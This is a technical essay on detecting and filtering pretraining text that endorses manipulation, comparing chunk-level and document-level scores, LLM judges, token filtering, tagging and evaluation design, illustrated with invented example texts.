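| Score | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The mean of the chunk scores ranked the two texts in the opposite order, at 0.135 and 0.65. A partial withdrawal should leave the score high, because in step 2 the model records what each rejection covers. A token disclaimer should also leave it high, because in step 3 the model gives the author's position on each passage.

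The last sentence of the prompt determines whether one bad section is enough to count the whole text as endorsing manipulation. Without it, one judge might score the handbook 0.9 because of its false deadline and another might score it 0.1 because of its nine good chapters, and both would have followed the instructions. A developer who prefers to delete only chunk 7 can use the list from step 1 and ignore the score.

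Some evidence supports asking for written reasoning first. When Li and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to multiple-choice questions, the effect of the right answer's position shrank from 8.1 to 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4 and from 12.1 to 2.7 for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, but stayed at 3.6 for GPT-5.2.

The list also makes some mistakes easy to catch. A simple program can check that every quotation occurs in the text and that the score is low when the author has rejected every listed passage. Checks like these can't find passages that the judge overlooked.

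The developer shouldn't treat the score as a probability. Duan and colleagues found an average gap of 12 points between stated confidence and accuracy for GPT-6-Luna, the most accurate of the 25 configurations they tested. A threshold of 0.5 therefore has no special meaning, and the developer should choose the threshold by comparing scores with human labels.

A judge can read a long text one chunk at a time while keeping the earlier chunks in context. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes using Google's Gemini to annotate facts in documents for pretraining. Annotation quality dropped sharply as documents got longer, but improved dramatically when the researchers passed Gemini the document in 512-token chunks within a single conversation, so that it had all the earlier chunks when annotating each new one. A manipulation judge could do step 1 chunk by chunk this way, then do the other steps after the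 last chunk.

This uses more tokens. If the model must reprocess the whole conversation for each new chunk, the handbook takes 28,160 tokens instead of 5,120. The instructions and the judge's own notes add more. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) lists prompts that exceed the model's input limit as one practical reason judges fail to return a valid score.

### A chunk scan followed by a full reading

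A two-stage design avoids having the judge read every document in full. A classifier that needs little compute scans all the chunks, and a document goes to the judge only if one of its chunks scores above a threshold. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built for dangerous biology is similar, using keywords first and then a classifier.

The scan is feasible at the scale of a training corpus. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes labelling about 11 billion chunks, 1.5 trillion tokens in all, with a small annotator model. The costs below are for a corpus of that size. All the figures in these estimates are assumptions, including the prices, which vary widely between models.

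| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Corpus | 1 billion documents with an average of 1,500 tokens |
| Documents sent to the judge | 2%, or 20 million |
| Average length of those documents | 6,000 tokens |
| Instructions and answer | 500 tokens each |
| Price of the judge | $1 per million tokens read, $5 per million written |
| Price of a graphics card for the scan | $0.50 an hour |

The documents sent on are longer than average because the scan, like any use of the maximum, flags long texts more often.

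At the speed Warner and colleagues measured, ModernBERT would scan the corpus in about 2,800 hours, for $1,400. The judge would read 130 billion tokens for $130,000 and write 10 billion for $50,000, bringing the total to about $181,000. Having the judge assess every document the same way would cost $4.5 million. Even if it wrote only a few words about each harmless document, the cost would exceed $2 million, because it would still have to read everything.

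A false alarm in the scan costs money but doesn't remove a harmless text, since the judge can still clear it. Suppose that 1 million of the billion documents endorse manipulation and that the scan catches 70% of them. If it sends 20 million documents to the judge, only 3.5% of those endorse manipulation. If the judge then flags 90% of the endorsing texts it reads and 1% of the harmless ones, 77% of the documents it flags endorse manipulation.

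The judge can't recover a text that the scan missed. If r₁ is the share of endorsing texts that the scan sends on, and r₂ is the share of those that the judge flags, then

overall recall = r₁ × r₂

With r₁ at 0.70 and r₂ at 0.90, overall recall is 0.63. A perfect judge would raise it only to 0.70. The developer can lower the scan's threshold and pay for more full readings. The next table uses invented values for four settings, with the same judge and the same average length for the documents sent on:

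| Threshold of the scan | Endorsing texts sent on | Whole corpus sent on | Cost of the judge | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.5% | $45,000 | 45% |
| Medium | 70% | 2% | $180,000 | 63% |
| Low | 90% | 6% | $540,000 | 81% |
| No scan | 100% | 100% | $4.5 million | 90% |

The first stage should therefore look for anything that might be manipulation, including warnings and court reports, and leave the judge to separate endorsement from discussion. However, a small classifier will most often miss polite advice and practices that the writer treats as normal, so the judge would seldom receive a text like the handbook. A large model might recognise chunk 7 at once, but it won't read the chunk if the scan scored it 0.05.

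The judge needs the whole document because, given only the flagged chunk, it would mark the memoir as endorsing manipulation without reading the withdrawal. At the assumed price, the median book costs about 8 cents to read. To counter dilution, the developer can also tell the judge which chunks the scan flagged. When Chen and colleagues gave six safety classifiers only the unsafe passage instead of the full input, recall rose from 48% to 70%. Listing the flagged chunks alongside the full text would also keep the context, though it might make the judge too likely to agree with the scan.

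## Which unit matters to the model trained on the text?

A judge that reads the whole memoir scores it 0.05, because the coach has taken back all his advice by the end. But a model trained on the memoir gets it in fixed-length pieces and learns from every token, including 4,096 tokens of advice that come before the coach first expresses regret.

### How documents become training windows

A training window is the stretch of tokens that the model being trained processes at once. Developers fill every window, because empty positions waste computation. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which is to join all the documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cut the result into windows of equal length. A cut can fall anywhere, even in a document much shorter than the window.

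The model can't draw on anything outside its window. In one of their examples, a news report gives the time of an earthquake, and a summary at the end mentions "Monday morning". If a cut separates the two, nothing in the second window supports that detail, and the model learns to state details it has no source for.

Their alternative, best-fit packing, cuts only documents that are longer than the window. It then puts each piece, longest first, into the fullest window with room for it. Suppose windows hold 8 tokens and five documents have 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens. The usual method cuts three of the documents, while best-fit packing cuts only the one with 14. On a large web collection with 2,048-token windows, best-fit packing needed 0.0024% more windows than the usual method. Models trained this way also had a relative gain of 16.8% on tests of how well they follow the context they are given.

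Training teams fit documents into context windows in different ways. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 8,192-token windows with best-fit packing. According to *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), the NeMo training framework fills each window with the start of the next document and splits that document where the window ends. The team avoided these splits by packing the windows themselves and padding the leftover space.

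O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues both used 2,048-token windows for the first 500 billion tokens of training. If Text B starts a window, this is how it splits:

| Window | Tokens of Text B | Content |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 2,048 | Chunks 1 to 4, all advice |
| Second | 2,049 to 4,096 | Chunks 5 to 8, all advice |
| Third | 4,097 to 5,120 | Chunks 9 and 10, the rejection, followed by other documents |

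If the text starts at the beginning of a window, the rejection is in a different window from all eight chunks of advice. If it starts partway through a window, some of the later advice may share a window with the rejection. But the first four chunks never can, and at most two chunks of advice fit in a window with the complete rejection.

For the last 50 billion tokens of training, Tice and colleagues extended the window to 16,384 tokens, enough for the whole memoir. Even then, the usual method of joining and cutting documents would split the memoir 31% of the time. The median book in Freeburg's census would need five windows of that size, so an apology in its last chapter would still be separated from most of the book.

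Short windows can also make depiction look like endorsement. If the sales notes in the report of Mr Hale's trial run for three chunks, a randomly placed cut separates some of them from the prosecution's introduction 75% of the time with 2,048-token windows and 9% with 16,384-token windows. The next window then starts partway through the notes, and the model learns to predict advice about widows with nothing to show who wrote it. A classifier score near 1 for this piece would be accurate for the text the model was given, even though the full trial report doesn't endorse manipulation.

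Ding and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this loss, using a sequence in which every later symbol depends on the first. A model trained without the first symbol always predicts worse, but its disadvantage shrinks as later symbols repeat the missing information. Cutting up a court report should therefore do less harm if the report keeps mentioning that the notes are evidence than if it says so only once.

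### The model predicts the advice before it reaches the apology

Even a window that holds the whole memoir doesn't let the apology affect how the model predicts the advice. A language model learns by predicting each token from the tokens before it. For a window of N tokens, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log P(t₁) − log P(t₂ | t₁) − … − log P(t_N | t₁ … t_{N−1})

Here t₁ to t_N are the tokens, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The loss falls when the model assigns higher probability to the actual tokens.

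The terms for chunk 2 contain nothing from chunk 10. Text C, in which the coach never apologises, has the same first eight chunks as the memoir, so 4,096 of the 5,120 terms are identical for the two texts, however long the window is. On those tokens, both texts train the model to continue manipulative advice with more of it.

A long window does affect the remaining fifth. The model now predicts "It was wrong" with the advice in its context, so it can learn that a coach who talks like this may come to regret it. To predict the regret well, the model may also start to process such advice differently as soon as it appears. Whether this would make the model any less manipulative is unknown, because nobody seems to have trained models on texts like B and C and compared the results.

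A document score describes the author's final position, which a judge can infer because it reads the ending before scoring. What a model learns from a passage depends more directly on the passage and what comes before it in the window. By that standard, the consumer guide that opens with "Never follow it" is safer than the memoir, as long as the warning and the fraudster's script are in the same window. But the formula that reduced a chunk's score only for later rejections treated the guide as worse.

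The developer can use this when packing documents into training windows. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes methods that put related documents in the same window so that the model can connect them. In principle, a developer could place a warning about false deadlines just before the handbook that recommends them, though this too is untested for manipulation.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

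Because the loss is a sum over tokens, a developer can filter single tokens. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to produce models that knew little about medicine but still knew related subjects such as biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small for tests of real danger. They filtered FineWeb-Edu in three ways:

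| Method | What happens to a medical passage |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | The whole document leaves the training data |
| Loss masking | The model reads the passage, but its tokens don't count in the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them |
| Token removal | A placeholder replaces every medical token, and the placeholders don't count in the loss either |

They measured success as a slowdown in learning. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model that used a thirtieth of the computation, the slowdown is 30. For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

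Rathi and Radford also checked whether token filtering made models worse at predicting other kinds of text. They trained models of 521 million parameters with thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When token and document filtering made models equally worse at predicting medical text, token filtering did less damage to the prediction of biology papers. One of their labelled examples, an article about growing vegetables in water that mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing, shows why. A document filter has to keep the mention or remove the whole article, and the same choice applies to Text A.

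The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model outside medicine and biology. Teaching them medicine again took more medical tokens after token filtering than after document filtering: about twice as many with loss masking, and nearly nine times as many with token removal.

Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

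### Where the token labels came from

Labelling millions of words by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They selected 600 medical features of Gemma 2 9B. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one.

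They trained small classifiers on these labels. Their best one was built on two language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because a word such as "virus" can refer to medicine or computers depending on the surrounding text. For documents, they used the same design with labels from Claude Sonnet 4.

| Classifier | What it labels | F1 on test data |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | Tokens | 0.812 |
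| Two-directional model, 224 million parameters | Tokens | 0.894 |
| Two-directional model, 224 million parameters | Documents | 0.941 |

The document classifier had the higher F1 but made the worse filter. Even a correct decision about a document can remove a lot of harmless text or keep a medical passage, and F1 doesn't count either as a mistake. So a developer can't choose between chunk scores and document scores just by comparing the classifiers' F1.

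Labels for single tokens were not essential. In another test, Claude labelled whole sentences or documents, and each token took the label of the sentence or document it appeared in. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens. They were also marginally less effective as filters, and the gap widened with larger models. The method probably works because the errors average out, as a word like "catheter" appears mostly in medical documents while "the" appears in all kinds.

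Token classifiers also learned better from a weak model's labels. When a model with 13 million parameters supplied the labels, a larger token classifier became more accurate than that model, but a larger document classifier became less accurate.

Still, when Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their best classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold to remove more text can make up for a poor classifier, but only if the model is large enough to learn everything else from the text that remains.

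### Does this carry over from medicine to endorsement?

Removing a passage keeps more harmless text than removing the whole document, whatever the passage is about. In Text A, the two sentences about confused customers make up about 1% of the tokens, so removing only those would keep almost all of the handbook.

The result with coarse labels is the least likely to carry over. "Another buyer is coming in the morning" appears in sales manuals, court reports and warnings, so the words alone don't show which kind of text it came from. Document labels would also be wrong for most of the text. A label of 1 for Text A would train the classifier to treat refund rights as manipulative, and a label of 0 for Text B would train it to treat eight chunks of manipulative advice as harmless.

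A large language model would supply better training labels if it read the full text and quoted every passage that endorses manipulation. The quotations would give each token a label that takes the speaker into account. The small classifier would then need enough context to reproduce those labels, which rules out very short chunks.

The refusal results may not carry over either. Rathi and Radford think their filtered models learned to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to recognise a medical question. They contrast this with toxicity, where the same words also appear in harmless training text. Manipulation is similar, since honest sales manuals also mention customers, prices and deadlines. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were also poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, two fields within the filtered subject. A model never trained on manipulative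 advice might similarly struggle to distinguish a false deadline from a real one.

The slowdown figures measure how well a model predicts medical text. A model that is bad at predicting sales scripts could still lie to a customer. Rathi and Radford only hypothesise that their filtering results extend to misaligned behaviour.

### Five things to do with a flagged text

Once a score flags something, the developer can drop the document, cut out the passage, mask its loss, tag it or rewrite it. The table shows what each action would do to the two invented texts if applied to chunk 7 of Text A and to the eight chunks of advice in Text B.

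| Action | Text A, the handbook | Text B, the memoir |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the document | Nine useful chunks disappear with the bad one | The rejection disappears with the advice |
| Cut the passage | Nine chunks remain | An apology remains, without the tricks it refers to |
| Mask the loss | The model reads the false deadlines but isn't trained to write them | The model reads the advice and is trained to write only the rejection |
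| Tag the passage | A marker precedes the false deadlines | A marker accompanies the advice from the first chunk on |
| Rewrite the passage | Chunk 7 explains why the deadline is a lie | Every trick comes with the coach's regret |

Dropping the document is the only one of the five options that works with a document score alone. The other four require the location of the endorsement, so a developer who keeps only one score per text cannot use them.

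Loss masking suits the memoir surprisingly well. It drops the advice's 4,096 terms from the loss but keeps the advice in the context, so the model is trained to respond to such advice with "It was wrong". Token removal would train it to apologise after a long row of placeholders. The benefit of masking depends on the window length. With windows of 2,048 tokens, the model may predict the apology with none of the advice in its context, which is no better than cutting the advice out.

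Rathi and Radford also point out a drawback of masking. A model may still form useful internal representations of masked text, because it reads that text to predict what follows. In the handbook, the model would read the masked false deadlines just before predicting the cheerful chapter on paperwork, and might learn that nobody objects to them. Their experiments don't address this, because the aim was to remove medical knowledge, whatever the author's attitude toward it.

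Rewriting changes the text most and needs the most computation. Maini and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, to rewrite web text into more than 100 billion tokens of safer text. They also turned the most harmful texts into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into educational articles. The table shows how often their models complied with harmful requests after unrelated extra training in mathematics. Each row includes the data from the rows above it.

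| Training data | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Safest web text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Educational articles about the harms added | 20.0% |

Raw web text had given 38.8%, so the new dialogues and articles helped more than the rewriting did. These new texts already include the objection, so the developer doesn't have to work out whether an old author meant an apology. But the test used requests for many kinds of harmful help, and refusing those is different from being honest with a customer.

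### Tags beside the text they mark

Korbak and colleagues use the term "conditional training" for training on text whose sentences are marked "good" or "bad". The model learns what usually follows each marker. When someone uses the model, the software starts the text with the "good" marker, so the model can learn from bad sentences without imitating them by default.

Korbak and colleagues compared the two units directly. Earlier work had usually put one marker at the start of a document, and they found that marking each segment worked substantially better. Their result concerns toxicity, which often shows in a single sentence. Manipulation may show only in context. "Ask after the family first" sounds kind on its own, and a classifier that scored one sentence at a time would mark it "good". Marking short passages may still work best for manipulation, but the classifier should read the surrounding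 text when it scores each passage.

They faced a version of this problem themselves when they trained models to follow a style guide for code. They scored each line separately, although they note that whether a line breaks the rules can depend on earlier lines.

Maini and colleagues inserted the same warning marker at random positions throughout each unsafe segment. The number of markers equaled 5% of the segment's length, or about 26 in 512 tokens, which worked better than 3% or 10%. The model learns to predict the marker near unsafe text. As the model writes, the software can then discard, at each step, the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker next.

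The compliance rate was about 8% with the markers added to the training data described above, and about 30% when they were introduced only in post-training. Korbak and colleagues similarly found that markers reduced toxic output much more when they were present throughout pretraining than when they were added in a later stage. A developer who wants to tag manipulative passages should therefore do so before pretraining, which means scoring the whole corpus first.

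Neither study shows that a rejection at the end of a text protects the model. Korbak and colleagues' marker comes before the sentence it describes, so it can affect the prediction of every token in that sentence. Maini and colleagues' markers come about every 20 tokens, so even a short window of unsafe text contains many of them, whereas Text B has no warning for 4,096 tokens. The markers are also always the same, but a model has to interpret a sentence such as "I would ask you not to do any of it" before it can have any effect.

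### Do models discount what an unreliable source tells them?

A late rejection might still work in another way. If a model learns that certain sources are wrong, it might absorb less of what they say. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this on invented names for famous people, mostly with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. The experiment had two stages:

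1. The model trained on statements such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the invented name and "qwerty" is a random tag. It also trained on questions and answers about xyz. With one tag, the answers fitted the statement (xyz was a queen). With the other tag, they never did.
2. The model trained on new statements about other people, with the same two tags but no questions. The tag was now the only clue to whether a statement was true.

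Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new names better when the statement had carried the reliable tag. It had learned less from the source that had been wrong before, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this. The effect was small and first became noticeable at a billion parameters. It was stronger in larger models and when the tag predicted more reliably whether a statement was true.

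The tag's effect depended heavily on word order. In the standard statements, the tag came first and the famous person last. When the tag came after the fact it marked, the effect disappeared on direct questions about who the name referred to, and was weaker on questions like those in the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues link this to a known weakness of language models, which often fail to learn "B is A" from "A is B". If a tag loses much of its effect by coming a few words late, the memoir's apology, which comes thousands of tokens late, seems unlikely to do better.

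They also trained a model on plain English statements that used "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked who a name referred to, but not when asked about details such as where the person had lived. So even a denial in the middle of a sentence only partly stopped the model from linking the two names.

The experiment differs from the memoir in important ways. The coach's apology is in ordinary language, concerns a practice rather than a fact about a person, and doesn't depend for its meaning on many examples in other documents. A large model that had read many memoirs of regret might recognise the type on the first page and discount the advice from the start, much as the test model discounted statements with the unreliable tag. But the result supports putting tags at the beginning of a bad passage more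 than it supports relying on the passage's ending.

### The case that removal matters little

This effort may be unnecessary if a model's behaviour depends more on the good examples in its training data than on the bad ones. Tice and colleagues tested their keyword filter with and without added documents about well-behaved AI systems. The table gives the share of misaligned choices the models made after post-training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

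| When they added the good examples | Unfiltered data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 33.5% | 27.7% |
| Throughout training | 9.3% | 7.3% |
| In the last 50 billion tokens | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| In 1 billion extra tokens at the end | 9.4% | 12.4% |

The filter helped by about six points when there were no good examples. When there were, it helped by one or two points or made things worse. Each condition had only one model, so differences this small could be chance. Tice and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't worthwhile when a developer adds good examples.

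The equivalent for manipulation would be to add texts in which somebody considers setting a false deadline and decides against it. If that worked as well, a missed chapter in a handbook would hardly matter, and neither would the choice between chunk and document scores. But a test of a crude keyword filter doesn't show how much a precise one would add. The good examples also covered the same situations as the test questions, and writing examples for every way of manipulating people is harder.

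The other argument comes from research on the quality of training data in general. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Small models did better when trained on the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, did best on the unfiltered sample.

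Even deliberately nonsensical text did little harm. When Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order, the larger models eventually did better than without them, apparently because related words still appeared together. Documents made of random letters made almost no difference to large models. The researchers suggest that a large enough model can handle bad text in parts of the network that don't interfere with what it learns from good text.

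If so, a large model could learn how manipulative handbooks sound without becoming manipulative itself. The experiments measure how well a model predicts educational and web text and how it does on standard benchmarks, so they don't test this. A model that predicted the false deadlines in Text A perfectly would get a better score for it.

Mohri and colleagues also expect text that looks normal but is wrong to do harm at any scale. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. They found little text of this kind in Common Crawl when they checked documents against questions on subjects such as astronomy and religion. Polite advice to deceive customers is more like the false sentence about France than like scrambled words, since it reads like any other business advice. Nobody seems to have counted how common such advice is in web text.

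Their result also leaves filters useful today. They project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on a standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. Until training runs reach that scale, developers will keep running quality filters over their data, and they can score it for manipulation in the same pass.

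## How can a scoring rule for long texts be tested?

Someone has to measure how often these scores are wrong before a developer acts on them. Overall accuracy on a labeled random sample of the corpus hides errors on long texts, because most documents are short and most are harmless. A scoring rule could have high accuracy and still miss chapters that endorse manipulation in long texts, or flag long texts that are harmless.

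An invented sample of 10,000 texts contains 100 that endorse manipulation. Ten of those are long, with the endorsement well past the opening. The other 9,900 texts are harmless, and they consist of 9,800 texts that are one chunk long and 100 books of 100 chunks each. The table is based on the assumptions that the third rule finds every endorsement and that its false alarms are independent.

| Rule | Accuracy | Long endorsing texts flagged | Long harmless texts flagged |
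|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 99.0% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 100 |
| Judge the first 512 tokens perfectly | 99.9% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 100 |
| Take the highest chunk score, with 2% false alarms per chunk | 97.2% | 10 of 10 | 87 of 100 |

The rule with the best accuracy never finds a bad chapter in a long text, yet its overall recall is 90%. The third rule flags almost every harmless book, but those 87 errors are less than 1% of the sample. A single figure for a set of ordinary web pages, such as TTP-Eval, can also obscure errors on long texts.

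### Building the test set

Annotators should label passages and whole texts separately, because a text can contain eight endorsing passages and still reject manipulation overall, as Text B does. They also need a written rule for what counts as endorsement. A developer could adapt the rule in *DECOR* (2026), a method for auditing deception by language models. A text breaks that rule if it offers deceptive content for people to rely on or use, but not if it only mentions, quotes, criticises or warns about such content. A separate rule covers wording that makes deception seem ordinary, such as the handbook's presentation of its false deadlines.

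Long texts that endorse manipulation are hard to collect. If one text in 1,000 does so, annotators would have to read about 200,000 texts to find 200, and most of the 200 would be short. Inserting a section that endorses manipulation into harmless handbooks is easier. The developer could use handbooks of 10, 25, 50 and 100 chunks and put the section at the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end. A second copy of each handbook would get a harmless section on the same subject in the same place.

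*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a similar test for AI reviewers of scientific papers, with 3,365 errors inserted into 74 papers. A reviewer got credit for an error only if it quoted the altered text and a language model judged that its explanation matched the error.

A manipulation test should similarly count a detection only if the flagged chunk is the inserted one, because a rule can flag the right document for the wrong reason. If each handbook had 100 chunks and was scored by its highest-scoring chunk, a classifier that flagged 2% of chunks at random would appear to have a recall of 87%. If a judge gives only a document score, the developer can compare its results on the two copies of each handbook.

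Reversals need a set of their own. The developer takes a text like the first eight chunks of the memoir and adds three endings of equal length:

| Ending | Correct document score |
|---|---|
| The coach withdraws everything he taught | Low |
| The publisher "does not condone dishonesty", and more scripts follow | High |
| The coach explains how to file receipts | High |

The table assumes that a sincere withdrawal clears a text. The endings should be the same length because some rules give longer texts higher scores. By the twin-text argument, no rule based only on accurate endorsement scores can separate the first ending from the third.

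The harmless texts used to measure false alarms should be real and include consumer guides, trial reports and novels about swindlers. A book assembled from 100 unrelated web pages is a poor substitute because it would hide any clustering of false alarms.

### Measures and numbers of texts

| Measure | Calculation | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recall by depth | Share of inserted sections found at each position | Truncation, or a bias towards the beginning |
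| Recall by length | Share of inserted sections found in handbooks of each length | Dilution |
| False alarms by length | Share of harmless texts flagged in each length group | A threshold that is too low for long texts |
| Pairs ordered correctly | Share of pairs in which the text that still endorses manipulation scores higher, with ties counting half | Blindness to withdrawals |

Guessing would order about half the pairs correctly. With 100 pairs, the number ordered correctly by guessing has a standard deviation of 5, so a result above 60 is unlikely to be luck. But a rule that gives the withdrawal 0.79 and the receipts 0.80 orders the pair correctly and still flags both texts at a threshold of 0.5. The developer should also report how often the threshold falls between the two scores, and how often a token disclaimer alone is enough to clear a text.

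Small tests can't separate good recall from mediocre recall. With 50 texts, a rule whose true recall is 90% will usually find between 41 and 49 of the inserted sections, and one with 80% will usually find between 34 and 46. The standard formula for the number of texts needed in each of two groups is

n = (1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recalls and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For recalls of 80% and 90%, n is 199.

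Four lengths and five depths make 20 combinations, so a full comparison takes about 4,000 texts, or about 200 per combination. The developer could write 200 endorsing sections and insert each one at every combination of length and depth. The overall recall would then be only about as certain as a result from 200 texts, since one unusually subtle section would count 20 times.

A smaller design uses 50 texts per combination, or 1,000 in total. That gives 250 texts for each length and 200 for each depth, which is enough to compare lengths or depths but not to show that a rule fails specifically in the last chapter of long books.

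Comparing two rules on the same texts can take fewer texts. If the better rule finds a section that the other misses in 12% of the texts, and the reverse happens in 2%, about 110 texts are enough. Measuring the false alarm rate takes more texts because false alarms should be rare. To measure a rate of 2% to within one percentage point, the developer needs about 750 harmless texts in each length group.

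It also helps to test rules that ought to fail, such as flagging everything or reading only the opening. *EditPropBench* (2026), a test of whether software updates a changed fact throughout a scientific manuscript, includes several such baselines to check whether they get higher scores than they should.

### What existing data offers

The best-known collection of texts with marked passages comes from research on propaganda. For *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) had professional annotators mark every use of 18 techniques, such as appeals to fear, in 451 articles. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes a public competition held the next year, which used an enlarged version of the collection with 14 categories.

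Two recent datasets together have labels for both passages and whole texts. *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (Afroz, Vardhan and colleagues, 2025) collected Indian news articles about a disputed citizenship law and the farmers' protests. Annotators read each article in full and labelled it as pro-government, pro-opposition or neutral. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, October 2026) marked fragments of the same articles for 20 persuasion techniques.

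Dialogue is the main source of labeled examples for manipulation itself. In *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), three students labeled each of 4,000 short film dialogues for whether one character manipulates the other.

| Data | Size | Agreement between annotators | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 2020 competition | 536 articles, 8,981 fragments | 0.30 and 0.34 for two pairs, before discussion | F1 of 52% for finding fragments, 62% for naming the technique |
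| Indian news | 1,266 articles, 3,922 fragments | 0.63 for fragments, 0.61 for whole articles | F1 of 41% for fragments, 74% and 78% for whole articles on the two topics |
| Film dialogues | 4,000 dialogues | 0.60 | Accuracy of 77% |

The agreement figures are based on different measures, so they show only that agreement was moderate at best. The 52% was calculated with scoring software in which the organisers later found a bug, though the corrected ranking was much the same. The 77% is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered yes would score about 69%, the share of dialogues in that test that were manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues as manipulative.

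None of these collections can test the scoring of a handbook. The propaganda labels mark techniques that an article uses on its own readers, whereas chunk 7 of Text A recommends a technique for use on somebody else. Because it does so in plain language, even a perfect propaganda detector might not flag it. The articles in the 2020 competition average 875 tokens, less than two chunks, and the original 451 articles have about one marked fragment for every three sentences, so they can't show how a rule scores a long text in which only a few passages endorse manipulation.

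Researchers can use the Indian articles to test whether fragment scores predict a label for the whole text, but that label gives the article's political side, not whether it approves of manipulation.

*MentalManip* has a different problem, because its labels concern the characters. If one character in a film lies to another, the dialogue counts as manipulative, but a classifier for endorsement should score it near 0 because it only depicts manipulation. The same applies to *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025), which presents 5,000 dialogues from web videos.

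Later propaganda collections are larger or cover more languages, but have similar gaps. One from 2023 has about 1,700 articles in six languages, according to *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026). *Legend at ArAIEval Shared Task* (2023) reports that the winning system in that year's competition scored an F1 of 36% to 55% on the languages it had trained on. The Slavic corpus has 222 parliamentary debates and social media texts, with 7,412 marked fragments. Its annotators had most trouble with techniques that depend on what someone said earlier, such as misrepresenting an opponent's argument.

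A much larger collection, QProp, has labels for about 51,000 whole news articles. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) explains that each article gets the label of the outlet that published it. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues warn against using such labels for testing, because propaganda outlets also publish objective articles to gain credibility. Similarly, a dishonest company's handbook may be harmless.

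In May 2025, *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* noted that no existing dataset separated manipulation from rational persuasion. It proposed building one from about 2,000 Reddit comments, but that dataset would still not cover long advice and business texts.

Producing such labels for long texts would be slow. The 451 propaganda articles took 395 hours of work, and at that pace a text as long as the handbook would take about four hours. Each text would also need more than one annotator. In the first round, 11,122 fragments were marked by only one of the two annotators, and 53% of these remained in the final labels after discussion. If the labels came from a single annotator, fragments that a classifier correctly found but the annotator had missed would be counted as false positives.

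### Should annotators read the passage or the whole text?

An annotator who reads only a passage may label it differently from one who reads the whole text. The evidence on how often this happens comes from studies of toxicity in online conversations. For *Toxicity Detection* (2020), two groups labelled 250 Wikipedia comments, one with context and the other without. The group with context labelled nine comments toxic that the other group did not, and the reverse happened for four comments. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), which covers 10,000 posts, also reports that context usually didn't change how toxic a post seemed. When it did, it mostly made the post seem less toxic.

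*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) describes a test in which the same annotators labelled tweets twice, three months apart. The first time they saw only the tweet, and the second time they also saw up to five earlier ones. The labels changed for 12% of the tweets, but not always because of the context. In 14% of the changed cases the tweet was so unclear that either label was arbitrary, and in 31% the context didn't seem to matter.

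The share could be higher for manipulation in long texts, where the words that identify a speaker may be many pages away, but nobody seems to have measured it. The table shows how three ways of reading would affect two of the invented passages.

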